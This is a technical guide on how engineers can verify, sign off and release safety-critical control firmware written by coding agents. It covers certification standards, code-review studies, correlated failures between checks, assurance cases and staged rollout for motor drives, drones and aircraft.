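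Coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a line of code turns the drive on only if the operator has enabled it and there is no fault. DO-178C requires tests to run that line at level C and to produce both outcomes at level B. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which here takes three tests: enabled without a fault, disabled without a fault, and enabled with a fault.

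These rules apply to generated code too. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) measured level B coverage for a drone's collision-avoidance software, some of which a tool had generated. But full coverage is weak evidence of correct control. The agent's first averaging code has no branches, so one run achieves full coverage at every level, even though the drive no longer settles in time.

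V-Model Extension's *DO-178C* describes independence as verification by someone, or something, other than the developer. When an agent writes the code, an engineer who wrote the prompt, answered the agent's questions and accepted its design has in effect developed the code too, and should not count as its independent reviewer. A second copy of the same model should not count either without further argument, since it may make the same mistakes as the first.

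### Why an agent's output counts as ordinary code

Engineers already rely on some tools without checking everything they produce, which the standards allow if the tool is qualified first. Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, explains that qualification is needed because a code generator's undetected error could end up in a car's most safety-critical software. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) states that aviation organisations must qualify a tool under a companion standard, DO-330, before relying on its output without full manual verification.

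Coding agents are hard to qualify. According to *ESBMC*, DO-330 calls for a document that specifies the tool's intended behaviour and limits, a plan to verify it, a process for reporting faults, and controls that keep everyone on the qualified version. It is hard to specify the intended behaviour of a model that accepts any instruction in English and may answer the same one differently each time. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) adds that each new version needs a new qualification, which is slow and expensive. A model's developer might also withdraw it before a company finishes qualifying it.

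ISO 26262 lets a company check a tool's output instead of qualifying the tool. A tool that could introduce or miss an error is rated TI2, the higher of two impact ratings. A second rating runs from TD1, for high confidence that someone will catch the tool's errors, to TD3, for low confidence. TI2 with TD1 gives tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification, while TI2 with TD3 gives level 3. A coding agent can therefore be at level 1 in a company that independently checks all the agent's code and at level 3 in one that does not.

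itemis' *tool qualification*, a software vendor's guide, likewise points out that later checks are often a sufficient safeguard. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, proposes this for cars: classify every AI tool, then check the generated code with conventional methods such as static analysis and coverage. The bargain works only if the checks really happen. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, conclude that AI-written code accepted with minimal review has no path to certification under any of the three standards.

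The same logic applies to AI that checks work. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a tool at the chip maker NVIDIA that reviews software requirements. The tool cannot edit them, and engineers may not use its findings as the only evidence that a requirement is adequate. Di Miscio and Saracino rate it TI2 and TD1, so they expect it to need no qualification. That rating depends partly on people and later checks catching what the tool misses. If engineers came to trust the tool and read less carefully, the rating would become wrong even though the tool had not changed.

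### What regulators have said

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applied this principle to AI tools in a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

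Most of EASA's recent AI documents concern AI that operates as part of an aviation system, not AI that writes the system's code. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI under the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, it published a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present (EASA, 2026). That subject includes a neural network that steers a drone, but firmware that an AI agent wrote and that no longer changes raises the older question of how to verify software.

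EASA is starting to develop rules specifically for AI tools. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by EASA's Waller, lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, published by the drone-rules site 120magl, reports that the November 2025 proposal excludes AI verification tools that have no independent human check. If that reading is right, a manufacturer could not use the proposal to justify having AI as the only reviewer.

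Britain's Military Aviation Authority takes a similar view of evidence. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) treats AI like any other development approach, so developers must assure the result to the required level. It adds that testing in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible and cannot replace a sound development process, and it recommends conventional safety monitors to limit what the AI can do. In the United States, the FAA (2024) calls AI an engineering tool in its slides and leaves applicants to demonstrate compliance. The UK's civil regulator, the CAA, plans to publish its first AI guidance in early 2027.

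The standards for cars and machines are still being updated to cover AI. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical products, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. An aviation standard for products that contain AI, ED-324, was due by the end of 2026. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 already covers one part of sign-off by requiring a log of the safety software versions loaded onto a machine after its sale. The log must be available for five years after each upload, whether a person or an AI wrote the software.

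### Small drones and passenger aircraft

The required evidence depends mainly on who could get hurt. Airliner code whose failure could cause a crash must meet DO-178C level A. In the EU, a hobbyist may fly a home-built drone under 25 kg within sight and far from other people without anyone approving its software.

Between these extremes, many regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. It rates the risk to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and converts the result into one of six assurance levels (SAILs). The Military Aviation Authority accepts this method for military drones that don't need full certification. The UK CAA's *CAP 3266 Test & Evaluation Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) describes a streamlined approval route for test sites, initially for operations at SAIL 2. Four sites have been approved so far.

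The same firmware can therefore need very different evidence depending on where it runs. An agent's new attitude controller for a drone might need little formal approval for flights over an empty field, but much more for flights over a town. US space launch rules follow a similar principle. Under *Computing systems* in the Code of Federal Regulations, operators rate safety-related software by how much control it has over a hazard and how severe the hazard is.

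### How well people review code

Reviewers of AI-written code can approve plausible code without enough scrutiny or reject useful code despite sufficient evidence (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026). Recent experiments have tested whether knowing that an AI wrote the code makes people more likely to make either mistake.

The largest study took place at Microsoft, where nearly all participants used AI in their own coding. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers each review four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to the ratings, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author appeared to be junior.

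The AI label had a strong effect in another study, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026). The 111 students and 14 professionals tested tended to drop the patch they had first chosen once they learned that a language model had written it, regardless of its merit. A company should record which code an agent wrote, but the reviewer may judge the code more fairly without seeing that label or the author's rank.

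Reviewers may spend longer on code they believe is AI-written without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that sometimes carried an AI label. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for one complex 25-line piece, and many believed they were reading it more thoroughly. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length as on unlabelled code, which suggests that they scanned it in no more detail.

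None of these experiments measured how many faults the reviewers found. Some of the Microsoft engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, until Butler and colleagues required at least one. Making reviews more formal may not help much. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites older experiments in which more formal reviews took longer but found no more defects.

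An AI-written review can also narrow a person's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), some of the 29 developers started from a review written by ChatGPT. According to the summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), they focused on the places the AI had pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere. The sample was small and the model is now old, but reviewers can take the simple precaution of writing down their own findings before they open the AI's.

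### Whether AI reviewers do better

AI reviewers can find faults that people miss. Sashiko is an AI reviewer for changes to the Linux kernel. Its developers tested it on the bugs behind 1,000 recent fixes, and it found 53.6% of them. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the sample. This result strongly supports using such a tool alongside a human reviewer. It does not show that the tool could replace the human, because the sample leaves out every bug that human reviewers had caught.

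In other tests, AI reviewers missed most faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 584 changes with known defects, and the strongest found about a third. In the earlier *CR-Bench* (2026), all four AI reviewers missed every memory fault, which the paper describes as natural because such faults usually show up only when the program runs. The stack overflow in the motor drive is a fault of this kind.

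*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied code that passes its tests but is still wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models, each at three levels of effort, reviewed 90 AI-written changes to the web framework Django. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Stricter tests and a manual check had classified 55 of the changes as wrong.

At low effort, the largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 67% of the wrong changes. At high effort it accepted 45%, the lowest share of any setting. Shen and colleagues calculated that roughly one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. If incoming changes were wrong at that rate, about one in 12 of those the model accepted at high effort would be wrong, even if it never rejected a correct change.

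The true performance may be better, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. The reviews were cheap, at about nine cents each for Opus 5.5. But the study had no human reviewers for comparison, and it tested changes to Django, a web framework that doesn't control motors or handle hardware interrupts.

Faults that require knowledge of the machine may be even harder to catch. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted single bugs in short Python functions, and AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of them, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong interpolation method. Claude reviewed it five times, and each time it raised a different concern, about sorting, and declared the function correct. Reviewers could similarly miss a filter that looks sensible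 but delays the over-current check.

People and AI also tend to notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave. In 109 of the 139 cases where both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. The AI commented more on formatting, while people commented more on what was missing. These files are not control code, but missing requirements are a serious problem in control code too.

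Adding AI review to human review creates extra work, since somebody must check the AI's comments. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers reported that the comments were incomplete at least half the time. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study of open-source projects in which developers rejected most comments from AI agents. Di Miscio and Saracino still prefer a tool that raises too many alarms to one that misses defects. That preference makes sense for a motor drive as long as the reviewer keeps reading the alarms.

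### What a careful reader still misses

Reviewers cannot reliably estimate from source code how long it will take to run. The 64-bit repair to the clamp function may run more slowly than the original, but nothing in the edited line shows this, and a reviewer would approve it. Reviewers can require a new timing bound after such a change.

Rare interactions are just as hard to see. With the motor drive's mismatched current targets, the code that writes the pair and the code that reads it each look correct, and they may be in different files. If the agent changes only one of those files, the reviewer may never see the other. The reviewer needs to know which interrupts can run at each point where the code writes shared data, and that information has to come from an analysis or a rig test.

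The amount of code is another problem for reviewers. Khojah and colleagues gave participants up to ten minutes for files that averaged 77 lines. At that pace, Burke's 10,000-line drone command station would take about 22 hours to read without a break. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects in which lines of code added rose by 281% in the first month after the projects adopted the coding agent Cursor. The gain faded after two months. They also cite data from more than 10,000 developers, in which time spent reviewing each change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

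Di Miscio and Saracino at NVIDIA estimate that comparing all the related documents in a product by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. No signer can read everything at that scale, so reviewers have to use the hazard analysis to decide what to read closely. In the motor drive, they should read the interrupt handler, the switch-off path and the sensor scaling line by line. They can rely on tests for the code that draws the status display, provided that code cannot delay the current loop or write to the loop's memory.

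## Combining the checks and deciding on release

No check covers every fault, so a signer needs several checks that miss different faults. The table shows how well each available check detects nine kinds of fault. "Finds" means the check covers every case as long as its assumptions hold. "May" means the check can catch the fault but can also miss it.

| Fault | Stability analysis | Code proof | Timing bound | Rig with simulated plant | Restrained machine | Runtime monitor | Expert review |
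|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirement | No | No | No | May | May | No | May |
| Unstable control law | Finds | No | No | May | May | May | May |
| Overflow | No | Finds | No | May | May | May | May |
| Missed deadline | No | No | Finds | May | May | May | May |
| Data race | No | May | No | May | May | May | May |
| Driver error | No | May | May | May | May | May | May |
| Mishandled sensor fault | No | May | May | May | May | May | May |
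| Wrong plant model | No | No | No | No | May | May | May |
| Changed board part | No | No | No | May | May | May | May |

Only three rows contain a "Finds", so for the other six the engineer depends on checks that sometimes miss the fault. A wrong plant model is especially easy to miss because the stability analysis and the rig usually rely on the same model. The model with a rigid shaft, for example, would make the results of both misleading.

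Checks of the same general type can overlap very little in the faults they catch. Wei and Zhu ran three formal verifiers on AI-written Java controllers for robots. In 15 runs, the agent worked until its code compiled and converted cleanly into formal models, without seeing the verifiers' results. Every final version failed at least one verifier. Six failed only Dafny and two failed only Isabelle, so dropping either verifier would have let faulty versions through. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-written security software, using proofs to rule out some kinds of defect and tests against independent programs to look for others.

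### Measuring how often a check misses

Engineers can estimate a check's miss rate by planting known faults, a method called mutation testing. For the motor drive, the procedure might be:

1. Start from a version that passes every check.
2. Make 50 copies and put one fault in each, such as a reversed comparison or a missing reset.
3. Discard the copies that still behave correctly.
4. Run the check on the rest and count how many pass.

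The third step matters because some changes are harmless. If the clamp function tests `v >= 24000` instead of `v > 24000`, it returns 24,000 at the limit either way. Suppose four copies are excluded for this reason and the rig passes six of the remaining 46. The measured miss rate is 13%, but with so few faults the true rate could be from about 5% to 26%.

When tests fail to detect a planted change, someone has to determine whether the change is harmless or the tests missed a real bug. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 planted changes that an extended set of tests had failed to detect. Nine behaved exactly like the correct code, and 49 were serious bugs in unusual cases. For example, one task was to count how often a piece of text occurs in a longer one, and no test searched for an empty piece.

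The result also depends on the requirement behind the check. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) used language models to translate software requests into formal rules, then checked AI-written code against those rules. Across nine tasks, a search based on the researcher's own reference rules flagged 71 of 72 planted bugs, but an ordinary user has no reference rules. One of the bugs could lose data in a power cut because the program issued the command to save a file while some of the data was still in a buffer. That version passed every test the models had written and satisfied both AI translations of the request.

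Planting faults in code therefore doesn't measure how often people miss a wrong requirement. To measure that, an engineer could change the drive's switch-off limit from 40 to 70 µs in a copy of the requirements and see whether the reviewers notice.

### Planted faults and an AI's own faults

A measured miss rate is useful only if tests that catch the planted faults also tend to catch real ones. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) calls this relationship coupling. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites studies that found strong coupling in conventional software, but those studies date from 2014 to 2022, before coding agents were in common use.

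AI-written code has a different mix of faults from human code. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that code from three models was simpler and more repetitive than human code, but had more unused elements, leftover debugging code and high-risk security flaws. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found very large numbers of functions that accept an input and never use it. That is often harmless in Python, but in the motor drive a function might accept the fault signal, ignore it and turn the output on. A tool that plants faults by swapping `>` for `<` would not produce this fault.

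Language models can plant more varied faults, and *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (2026) uses them to plant faults in models of control software. But these faults are deliberate departures from the language model's interpretation of the requirement. Its real mistakes often come from the interpretation itself, so they may be harder to catch than the planted ones.

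The agent's own rejected versions are a better source, because they contain faults it actually made. They still make the checks look more effective than they are, because they include only faults that some check caught. Faults that turn up after release are rarer and more informative, so a manufacturer should add each one to the collection.

### Why miss rates do not multiply

Two checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% (10% of 10%) only if they miss faults independently. If a fault that gets past one check is more likely to get past the other, more than 1% will get past both.

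Suppose instead that 5% of faults come from a wrong requirement that every check shares, and that each check independently misses 10% of the rest. The share that gets past two checks is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0595, or about 6%

| Number of checks | All misses independent | 5% of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

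A third check barely helps. A review that caught half of the requirement errors would help more, reducing the share of all errors that get past two checks from 5.95% to 3.45%.

Even when two checks share no mistake, faults can get past both more often than the product of their miss rates, because some faults are hard for every check to find. Suppose each check misses 2% of ordinary faults and 82% of a difficult tenth, such as data races. Each then misses 10% overall, and multiplying those rates gives 1%. But if their misses are independent within each group, 6.8% of faults get past both. Multiplying can also be too pessimistic. If one check misses only timing faults and the other only overflows, no fault gets past both.

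The classic evidence is the 27-version experiment mentioned earlier, which Knight and Leveson (1986) report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

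At least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

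In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

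Having three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst count fell from 10,469 to 419, but the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419, because voting can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share.

Using different models helps more than using different prompts. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, which is also where a motor drive is most likely to do damage.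 Several of the models were old, but newer ones may not fail more independently, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

These experiments compare programs rather than checks, but the same problem probably affects checks, because a test writer, a reviewer and a contract writer all start by interpreting the same requirement. Shashank gives some direct evidence. Each of ten requests contained a planted contradiction, and three Claude models resolved it the same way in nine of them. All 30 programs passed their authors' tests but broke a rule in the request.

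In all 45 cases where two AI translators produced different formal rules for the same hardware requirement, at least one rule was wrong. The translators agreed in 11 other cases and were wrong in two of them. An engineer can therefore use disagreement between models to identify rules that need review, but should give agreement little weight.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot show that programs fail independently in very reliable systems. Testing therefore cannot support a one-in-a-billion figure that a signer reaches by multiplying miss rates.

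### Ariane 5's identical backup

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the inquiry board's findings. The rocket had two units that measured its position and motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. In both, a value related to horizontal velocity became too large to convert to an integer, and the unit shut down, the backup about 0.05 seconds before the active one. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and steered the rocket sharply off course.

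A second unit protects against a broken component, but if it runs the same software as the first, it fails on the same input. The software had worked on Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity built up only a fifth as fast as Ariane 5's. The function that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

The specification, unit tests, system simulations and reviews also shared a gap, since none of them compared the real units with Ariane 5's new trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units on it. The full-system simulations used software substitutes for the units, and the reviews did not reveal that the tests were inadequate.

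### The release decision as an argument

Engineers had considered the dangerous conversion and decided that the value could not grow too large. Lions found no justification for this in the source code, and the volume of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers. An assurance case makes such assumptions easier to find. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines it as a structured argument in which evidence supports specific claims, which support a main claim about the system.

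For the motor drive, one main claim might be that the current never reaches 40 A in drives with board revision C and a motor inductance of at least 100 µH.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off within 40 µs is fast enough | A calculated peak of 38.7 A | The inductance never falls below 70 µH, even at high current |
| The comparator switches the output off within 40 µs | Rig recordings of injected over-currents | Every board has the same comparator and amplifier |
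| The code cannot turn the output back on for 100 ms | A proof and a search over interrupt timings | No other code writes to the output register |
| The code cannot raise the trip level | A circuit review showing that a resistor sets it | Nobody fits a different resistor |

All four claims must hold, so a thousand extra rig tests for the second cannot make up for a missing proof of the third. A reviewer should also check whether any pieces of evidence share a source. If the calculation and the rig both use the 70 µH figure from one data sheet, a misprint would undermine both. Measuring a real motor would provide separate evidence.

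If an assumption is unconfirmed, the signer can restrict the release. For example, the manufacturer could allow only 12 V supplies until someone measures the inductance. The current would then rise half as fast and peak at 38.7 A even if the inductance fell to 35 µH.

Stricter rules for accepting evidence let through fewer violations but leave more for people to review. In Shashank's hardware tests, accepting a requirement when one AI translation of it passed its proof let through 56 of 244 violations. Requiring both translations to pass let through 10. The strictest rule also required the two translations to be equivalent and all other requirements to be proved. It let through no violations, but it accepted only 31 of 104 translated requirements on the reference designs, so a person would have to examine the remaining 73.

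### Checks for three machines

The sets of checks below are reasonable starting points, not legal minimums.

| | Hobby drone over an empty field | Factory motor drive | Certified aircraft function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Written limits on height, speed and distance | Hazard analysis, with an expert confirming each limit | The same, with independent review |
| Control law | An established autopilot's law | Stability with the worst combination of parameters | Stability across the whole flight range |
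| Code | Compiler warnings and static analysis | Proofs for the control loop and switch-off path | Proofs or thorough tests for every requirement |
| Timing | Longest observed time, with a wide margin | A calculated bound for every task | A calculated bound for the final binary and processor |
| Testing | Simulation, then motors without propellers | Rig with fault injection, then a restrained motor | Rig, ground and flight tests |
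| In operation | Manual override and geofence | Separate comparator and watchdog | Separate monitor and a fallback with different software |
| Release | The owner, after a second person tries the kill switch | Named engineers for each part | Independent reviewers and the aviation authority |

The empty field protects people from faults that the drone's few checks would miss. In the motor drive, the comparator already limits the harm from most code faults that cause an over-current. The engineer should therefore spend much of the proof and review effort on dangers the comparator cannot detect, such as a motor that starts during maintenance or turns the wrong way.

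### Releasing in stages

Every check so far can miss a wrong plant model, so the manufacturer should expose people and equipment to the new firmware gradually.

| Stage | Motor drive | Drone | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | A motor bolted to a bench, with the supply raised from 6 to 24 V | Motors without propellers, then a drone held in a frame | Wiring faults, wrong scaling and electrical noise |
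| Limited envelope | One conveyor with nobody nearby and a 10 A limit | Flights at up to 3 m/s over an empty field | Real loads, resonance and wind |
| Small fleet | 20 drives at several sites for three months | Ten drones with trained pilots | Differences between parts and sites, and slow faults |

An envelope is the range of conditions in which the machine may operate. Lower limits leave more room for error. Under the geofence formula given earlier, a drone flying at 3 m/s needs to start braking 5.4 m from the fence, compared with 33 m at 15 m/s.

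But a limited operating envelope can hide faults. The original clamp function overflows when the error exceeds about 34 A. With a 10 A limit, a full reversal produces an error of only 20 A, so the drive could run for years without triggering the overflow. If the manufacturer then raises the limit to 20 A, the next full reversal produces a 40 A error and the function overflows. Each increase in the limit therefore needs its own tests, however well the previous stage went.

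If each drive runs for 2,000 hours a year, the small fleet accumulates 10,000 hours in three months. Without a failure, that supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only one per 3,300 hours. The fleet is useful mainly because its installations vary, but a problem that affects one installation in 50 would still be absent from a random group of 20 about two times in three. Drives that stay powered for all three months would also run past the 49.7-day counter reset, which a six-week rig test doesn't reach.

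### Stop conditions

The team should agree before each stage on what will end it, because afterwards it is easy to explain away a bad result. Some events should stop the stage the first time they happen:

- The motor moves without a command.
- The current exceeds the calculated peak.
- An update takes longer than its proven bound, even if it causes no harm.

The last two show that an analysis behind the release was wrong, so its other conclusions are also in doubt.

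Other events matter only when they become frequent. Suppose electrical noise normally trips a drive once every 1,000 hours, so the fleet should have about ten trips in 10,000 combined hours. Chance alone would produce 20 or more trips in only about one in 290 such trials, so 20 trips is a reasonable threshold for stopping the trial.

Someone must have the authority to stop the trial without waiting for a meeting. The manufacturer also needs a tested way to return every drive to the previous firmware, which must work with the current board and parameters. The update should begin only once the motor has stopped, or once a drone has landed.

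### What to repeat after a change

A change invalidates any evidence that depended on what changed. If each analysis lists its inputs, such as the source code, compiler version, board revision and motor data, a simple program can mark that analysis as out of date when any input changes.

| Change | What to repeat | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| An agent regenerates the code | Code review, proofs, timing bounds, stack analysis and rig tests | Hazard analysis, requirements and plant model |
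| The compiler or its settings change | Timing bounds, stack analysis, binary proofs and rig tests | Source-code proofs |
| A supplier substitutes a part | Every calculation that uses the part's data, then rig and restrained tests with the new part | Source-code proofs, if the input ranges still hold |
| The same firmware goes into a new machine | Hazard analysis, requirements, input ranges, stability and tests | Only evidence whose assumptions fit the new machine |

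An agent may produce different code from the same instructions, so regenerating a file counts as a change. The stability calculation remains valid only if the control law and its delay are the same. If the agent has seen the results of the held-back tests, the team also needs new tests.

Repeating automated checks can be quick. In a separate set of 15 runs in which the agent did receive the verifiers' results, Wei and Zhu's checks took less than 15 minutes per run, including those on every revision. No revision failed a check that an earlier version had passed. These results are encouraging, but the agent was making small corrections to small programs. A team can limit how much it has to recheck by confining the agent to one module and using memory protection to isolate the rest.

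A new compiler, or new settings on the same one, can expose a fault already in the source. Suppose the motor drive's main program waits for an interrupt handler to change a variable, but the programmer has not marked the variable as `volatile`, which in C forces the program to read it from memory each time. With the old settings, the program reads it each time anyway. With stronger optimisation, the program may read it once and keep reusing that value, so it waits forever.

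Replacing a part can be dangerous even when the firmware stays the same. Suppose a supplier replaces the drive's current-sensing amplifier with one that has the same scale but adds a 25 µs delay. The phase margin falls from 63° to 54°, so the current loop is still stable and may pass its ordinary tests. But the comparator uses the same amplifier, so it now takes up to 65 µs to switch the output off after an over-current, instead of 40 µs. If the output sticks fully on, the current now reaches 40.6 A and the transistors fail.
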